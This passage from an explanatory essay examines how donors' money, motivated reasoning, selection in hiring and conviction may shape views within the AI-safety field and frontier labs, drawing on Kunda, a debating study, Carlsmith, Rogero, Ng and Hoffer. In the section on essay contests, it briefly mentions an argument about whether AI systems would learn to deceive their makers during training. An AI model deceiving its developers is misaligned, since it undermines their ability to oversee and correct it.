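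The size of the field depends partly on donors' money. Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy. Donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on training and research, and many of the people they funded now work in labs, think tanks and government. Some would have ended up there anyway. Applications to MATS, a leading training programme for safety researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years, and it now accepts almost as small a share of applicants as Harvard, so interest has grown faster than the number of places donors fund. But with a tenth of the money, the field would have fewer reports and spokespeople, and probably less influence on the news.

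Coefficient says it is spending faster because AI is advancing quickly, AI companies' revenue is growing, and new donors are likely to appear soon. Its giving rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while lab staff and politicians became much more vocal. The grants and the public statements may now be reinforcing each other, and annual totals can't show how much each affects the other.

### Do the grantees follow a line?

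AI-safety advocates disagree in public about the most important practical questions, whereas a donor who controlled the movement should be able to keep them roughly in agreement. Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety are too close to the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. Karnofsky argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, while Tallinn pays for efforts to slow them down. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked, some of the angriest critics were safety campaigners.

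The people who advise on the grants disagree too. Lightcone Commons, which spends money from both Moskovitz and Tallinn, has fifteen evaluators. They include Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop the work that Anthropic's value depends on. Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, two of the most widely read commentators on these motives, are also evaluators and so have a role in distributing the money.

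This variety has limits. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her motive is obvious, but *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a 2023 discussion among effective altruists, shows that others in the movement took the worry seriously. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew its support for the researcher John Wentworth after objecting to statements he had made. The fund also says it doesn't want to pay for work likely to inflame public debate about AI. Researchers who depend on such grants have a reason to be careful, even if no donor tells them what to write.

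Critics and defenders both compare the donors with industry lobbyists, and the result depends on what they count. Lazzaro puts the 2022 federal lobbying bill of five big technology companies (Microsoft, Meta, Google, Apple and Amazon) at almost $69 million. Coefficient's AI commitments in 2025 were five times that, so portraying the movement as a few volunteers facing rich corporations is misleading. But most of Coefficient's money pays for research and training, and American tax law restricts lobbying by charities. Horizon, the part of the network that caused the most alarm in Washington, spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, about 4 percent of the five companies' total. The companies' total leaves out advertising, trade associations, state lobbying and the super PACs that some AI investors and executives finance. Politico later reported that IBM and Meta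 were leading a loosely coordinated campaign arguing that fears of advanced AI were overblown.

The donors have sometimes offered money for arguments against their own views. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for essays that would change its mind about AI in either direction. The fund collapsed before it could award them, and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller contest the following year. One of the two top prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon, and the other to an essay rejecting a standard argument that humans would suddenly lose control of AI. Another winner argued that there was less than a 1 percent chance that AI systems would, by default, learn to deceive their makers during training. A donor trying to buy alarm would have chosen different winners, although the prizes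 totaled only $225,000, a tiny amount compared with what Coefficient spends on people who share its worry.

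## Can people believe what they say and still be steered by their interests?

Money and status can shape this dispute even if everyone in it is honest. They can change people's opinions without their noticing. They can also affect who takes which job, even if nobody's opinion changes.

### How motivated reasoning works

*Motivated reasoning* means reaching, without conscious deceit, the conclusion that suits one's interests or identity. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed the experiments and proposed an explanation. People who only want to be right tend to search harder and use better methods, while people who want a particular answer search their memories for facts and rules that support it. A student who hopes to do well at university may remember more past successes than failures, and work out a theory of why people with her personality succeed. She feels she has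 weighed the evidence fairly because she doesn't realise she has consulted only part of what she knows.

Kunda also argued that people need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer to believe what they want, and that they often accept the unwelcome conclusion when they can't construct one. This suggests that interests influence beliefs most where evidence is thin. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so a clever person can make a reasonable case for almost any estimate of the danger.

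In the 1970s other psychologists had objected that people might reach flattering conclusions simply because past experience made those conclusions plausible, not because they wished them to be true. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) avoided this objection by studying four international debating competitions, which assign sides at random. The 473 debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the speeches, the researchers asked them how likely certain factual statements were to be true, and offered prizes for accuracy. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, the debaters had to judge whether more than 35 percent of British people in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen area did their country more harm than good.

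Debaters gave higher probabilities to facts that helped their side. They also became more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win. Each effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would typically put about 60 percent of one side above the other side's average, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. Each was about a fifth of the average effect in laboratory studies, but persisted after debaters spent an hour hearing the opposing arguments. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference.

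Lab staff spend years on one side of an argument rather than 15 minutes, and they have much more at stake than a trophy. Nobody knows whether the effect grows over that time. On this evidence the effect is small. It could tip someone who was undecided but would hardly make someone who found the danger absurd expect extinction. Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters whose beliefs already matched their assigned side scored higher, so a company that wants to be persuasive has a reason to hire believers.

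### A worried lab without a single convert

Hiring alone can produce a difference in opinion between a lab and the outside world. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 graduates are worried about AI (all the numbers are invented). Half of the worried graduates join a lab, hoping to make the technology safer, and a tenth of the other 900 join for other reasons. The lab then has 50 worried recruits out of 140, or 36 percent, while about 6 percent of the 860 graduates who went elsewhere are worried. No one has changed their mind, but an outsider who surveyed both groups might conclude that people inside the lab had seen something frightening, or that the company had taught them to sound frightened.

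Selection can also create agreement about what to do. Suppose the 50 worried graduates who joined think it is right for a worried person to help build AI, and the 50 who stayed away think it is wrong. If a recruit asks her worried colleagues whether she was right to join, they will all say yes. Their answers are honest but are very weak evidence, because the graduates who would have said no didn't join. If she had joined a group campaigning to halt AI, she would have heard just as consistently that helping to build AI is wrong.

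Selection is one possible reason for Samuel Marks's observation that senior staff at Anthropic tend to be more concerned. They may have learned more about the danger, but many of the company's earliest employees came from effective altruism, and early employees tend to be senior by now. Separating learning from selection would require asking the same people how concerned they are before they join and every year afterwards. The balance probably also differs between companies, since a lab whose leaders laugh at the danger may put off worried graduates.

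### The argument for building what you fear

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) explains why AI developers deny the danger by citing Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Yet hundreds of well-paid developers now acknowledge the danger. A safety researcher at Anthropic can keep their salary without thinking that AI is safe. The salary depends much more on thinking that Anthropic should keep building AI, so that is the belief to examine for bias.

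The case for building superintelligence is roughly that someone will create it whatever any one company does, and it would be better if careful people did it first. A company at the front can also study the most capable models, set an example to rivals and get a hearing from governments. On this view, careful people should build the technology, and fast enough to stay in front. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, and calls its position a "calculated bet". It also concedes there that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed more cautiously.

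| What the argument assumes | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Someone else would build it about as soon | Rivals slow down when a leading lab holds back, or governments enforce a limit |
| Careful developers would make it safer | The careful lab's methods fail on its own best models, or its models cause as many incidents as its rivals' |
| Being in front brings useful influence | Rivals and legislators ignore the lab's example, or the lab uses its influence to weaken rules |
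| The lab helps more than it speeds up the race | Its models and fundraising push rivals to move faster |
| The lab will stay careful when care is expensive | It drops its commitments when they threaten its lead |

The journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) casts doubt on the claim that someone else would have built the technology just as soon. She describes Amodei arguing, after GPT-2, that OpenAI should build a much larger model as fast as possible but delay its release, to gain time over less careful competitors. Some colleagues wanted to go more gradually. The result, GPT-3, prompted Google's head of AI research to propose pooling Google's computing power for one giant model, but the company's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised so much money for such a vague goal.

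Hao is a severe critic of OpenAI, and delaying the race by a few years would not have prevented it. Her account still suggests that people who thought the race was inevitable helped to start it. With several companies in the United States and China now competing, the claim that someone else will build superintelligence is much more plausible than it was in 2019, partly because people acted on it.

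A small bias that nobody notices could reverse a worried developer's decision about whether to build superintelligence, because the decision depends on quantities nobody can measure. Suppose a careful lab would certainly build it first if it tried, and that the lab's version would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, while a rival's would have a 30 percent chance (these numbers are invented too). If the careful lab holds back, the risk is 30 percent multiplied by the chance that a rival goes ahead. If that chance is 80 percent, the risk is 24 percent, and the careful lab should build. If it is 60 percent, the risk is 18 percent, and the lab should hold back. The lab should also hold back if a rival is 80 percent likely to go ahead but the lab's own version has a 25 percent chance of disaster instead of 20.

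Some evidence suggests that a leading lab can influence its rivals. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied safety precautions to its models' abilities. OpenAI published a comparable policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had also asked companies for safety policies before its November 2023 AI summit, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. Anthropic later dropped its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. That counts against the assumption that a lab will stay careful when caution hurts its business, even if Amodei is right that the company needed flexibility.

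The argument is coherent, because anyone who accepted all five assumptions would be right to build AI. It is also very convenient, because it lets someone who fears AI keep an absorbing job, valuable shares and a place near the centre of events. If Kunda is right, the argument's coherence is not evidence against bias, because even people who reason towards the conclusion they want need a good argument for it.

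Off the record, some AI researchers admit to both idealistic and self-interested reasons for their work. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews lab researchers at length about their beliefs, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that almost all of them expected mass job losses and some thought AI might kill everyone. She said they kept building out of hope for humanity, a belief that the technology was coming anyway, and a wish to secure their own future before AI created a "permanent underclass". Sun's interviews are not a representative survey, but her subjects had less reason than an executive speaking publicly to mention only their noble motives.

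### Critics inside the safety movement, and a reply

Some of the harshest criticism of this argument comes from people who also fear catastrophe. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, Joe Rogero of MIRI argues that nobody should work at a frontier lab. He thinks commercial pressure distorts what employees think and say, and that most safety work at the labs enables or excuses building stronger models. His example is training models on human ratings of their answers, a technique that safety researchers helped develop and that made chatbots marketable. He would judge a lab by whether it can notice that its safety efforts are failing and stop.

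Rogero also disputes the "better me than the alternative" argument for working at a lab. An engineer who makes it assumes that a replacement would have advanced AI just as much, that their own work will make AI safer, and that they couldn't do more good through policy. Rogero accepts that the replacement might be just as capable. But he doubts that one more researcher will make a lab much safer, and he thinks giving up on policy is clearly a mistake because many officials are privately worried and the public largely supports regulation. He suggests that engineers apply to policy groups instead, including MIRI, so he is competing with the labs for recruits.

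Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected to how much the argument relies on character. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes his summary of Anthropic's plan as "we are the good guys", with a say in what happens when AI becomes dangerous. Habryka didn't think the plan was bound to fail, but he said he was only marginally better at telling the character of Anthropic's leaders from that of FTX's, whom much of the movement had trusted until the exchange collapsed. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had also grown more worried about lab jobs by the time it updated *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024), though it still thought some people should take them.

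One of the fullest replies is *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He had spent nearly seven years as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the AI-safety movement's largest funder. Speaking only for himself, he gives a double-digit probability that AI destroys humanity's future, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic would play an important part in destroying it. In his view, no company has an adequate plan, and none should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He writes that the only viable excuse for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may do it anyway.

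Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. Labs can test the most powerful models, publish evidence of alarming behaviour, and support regulation with a credibility that outsiders lack. He adds that his own job could be worth doing even if the company did harm overall. Rogero claims that safety-minded people should try to restrain AI from outside the labs. Carlsmith replies that people inside the labs can help with that too, and that any pause would be wasted if nobody used it to learn how to make AI safe.

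Carlsmith acknowledges that his colleagues' opinions, his salary and his shares may bias him. He planned to keep his finances comfortable enough that he could leave, and to stay in touch with people who disagree. He published his views in detail before joining Anthropic, so readers can check whether they shift towards his employer's. One reader commented that the essay read like a full justification for turning the job down. Another asked what would have to happen before Anthropic should drop out of the race, a step Carlsmith thinks may one day be right. That is the most useful question to ask anyone who makes this argument, because conditions named in advance are harder to change later.

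### Everyone else's interests

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and now teaches and invests in AI, lists the rewards for warning of AI catastrophe in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter to readers of The Batch. They include burdens on competitors, excited investors, cheap publicity, the chance to play saviour, and business from helping AI companies comply with new rules. Ng also describes a gradual slide that doesn't require anyone to lie, in which someone gives a mild warning, enjoys the attention, gives a stronger one, and then feels obliged to stay consistent.

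Ng says he has seen this happen but doesn't name anyone, and he warns that any one person's motives are hard to guess. Amodei's published estimates barely moved between 2023 and 2025, which fits a wish to be consistent but not growing alarm. The same wish can affect sceptics. Ng compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars in 2015, so he would also find it awkward to change his mind.

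Sun told Qureshi that "doomer" had become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, and that young engineers gained more respect by founding a company that promised to replace all human labour. This is evidence against the idea that people in the industry generally warn of catastrophe for status, though such warnings may still win approval inside a safety team or an effective altruist group.

Michael Dickens, an effective altruist who favours slowing AI down, briefly checked four grantmakers for financial conflicts of interest. He found conflicts at Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund, but none at the Long-Term Future Fund. He also suspects that researchers who enjoy machine learning are too quick to conclude that their kind of research is the way to make AI safe, because a pause would take away work they love. Others have pointed out that the same suspicion would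 apply to theorists, who get a pleasant job at a non-profit by concluding that theory matters more. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to Dickens that he would be shocked if fewer than half of the safety staff he knew were strongly motivated by the danger.

Open Philanthropy required staff who investigated grants to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might cause a conflict. But if people don't notice their own bias, a grantmaker can declare an interest in good faith and remain just as biased, so it is safer for someone else to decide on the grant.

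Sceptics such as Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, and Marc Andreessen, who invests in start-ups, have at least as much money at stake. Yampolskiy points out that AI developers' careers, funding and share options depend on nobody obstructing their work, though his own reputation rests on arguing that AI may be uncontrollable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the safety community offers no standard argument for them to answer. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human labour, and they would have to consider closing it if they accepted that their work might destroy the world.

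| Who | What they stand to gain | A convenient conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Lab safety staff | Salary, shares and access to the best models | Safety work is best done inside a lab |
| Company leaders | Wealth and control of the technology | A careful company should lead |
| Grantmakers | Influence, and for some a stake in AI companies | The field needs more grants, and the labs they know are the good ones |
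| Campaigners outside the labs | Donations, recruits and attention | Nothing done inside a lab can help |
| Chip sellers, investors and capabilities researchers | Sales, profits and freedom from rules | The danger is science fiction |
| Critics of AI hype | Readers and a name for not being fooled | The warnings are a sales pitch |

Any of these conclusions could be true, but statements people make against their own interests deserve extra weight, as Hubinger's admission that Anthropic lacked a plan did. Carlsmith's statement that his new employer may help to cause human extinction is more informative than his statement that working there does good. A chip seller's admission that the danger was real would deserve the same extra weight.

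### Is sincerity reassuring?

*A Non-Cynical Reading of AI Risk Letters*, a 2023 essay from The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that sincerity is worse than greed. If the warnings were lies, the public could at least assume that the people giving them didn't expect a disaster. The essay describes the most committed believers as people who want to create a god or, failing that, announce a demon, and who see money and influence only as means to that end. It offers this as an interpretation, without new evidence, and concedes that most signatories of that year's letters were much more moderate.

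Hao has reported scenes that fit this description. In 2023, she and Charlie Warzel wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI for a leadership retreat and set it on fire. Sun encountered some more worrying beliefs. One conference-goer told her he feared that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things after superintelligence arrived. She doesn't think this view is common inside the labs, but someone who sincerely holds it is more dangerous than someone who only pretends to.

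The classic study of conviction is *The True Believer* (1951), by Eric Hoffer, a San Francisco dockworker and self-taught philosopher. Hoffer argued that mass movements attract frustrated people who want to escape themselves, and that a cause gives them back the faith they have lost in their own lives. He thought such people could shut out inconvenient facts, and could switch to an opposing movement and remain just as fanatical. He had no systematic data, and admitted that his book didn't avoid half-truths.

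Frontier labs fit Hoffer's theory badly in some ways. Their staff are mostly successful, and he thought a movement had passed its vigorous stage once it attracted people interested in their careers. Carlsmith doesn't sound like a fanatic, since he admits he is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic does good. Hoffer is more useful on sacrifice. Followers of opposing causes have died for them, and they can't all have been right, so an employee who gives up a fortune shows that the belief is sincere but not that it is well founded.

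Conviction can also be harder to deter than greed. A company that builds AI for profit should stop when fines, lawsuits or lost sales make the work unprofitable. Someone who thinks a rival's machine will probably kill everyone has a reason to carry on at a loss, to resist a regulator who would let the rival catch up, and to excuse a broken promise. But greed is safer only if the greedy person takes the danger seriously, because an executive who does not believe AI could cause extinction, and who faces no fines or lawsuits, has no reason to slow down.

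The best reply to those who fear conviction is that it has sometimes held people back. According to a 2024 profile in TIME, Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and held it back partly for fear of starting a race. The decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. Carlsmith takes such costly steps as evidence that Anthropic's early reluctance to push AI forward was genuine, though he adds that it could be overcome. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude less than four months later, since the fear of starting a race no longer gave it the same reason to wait.
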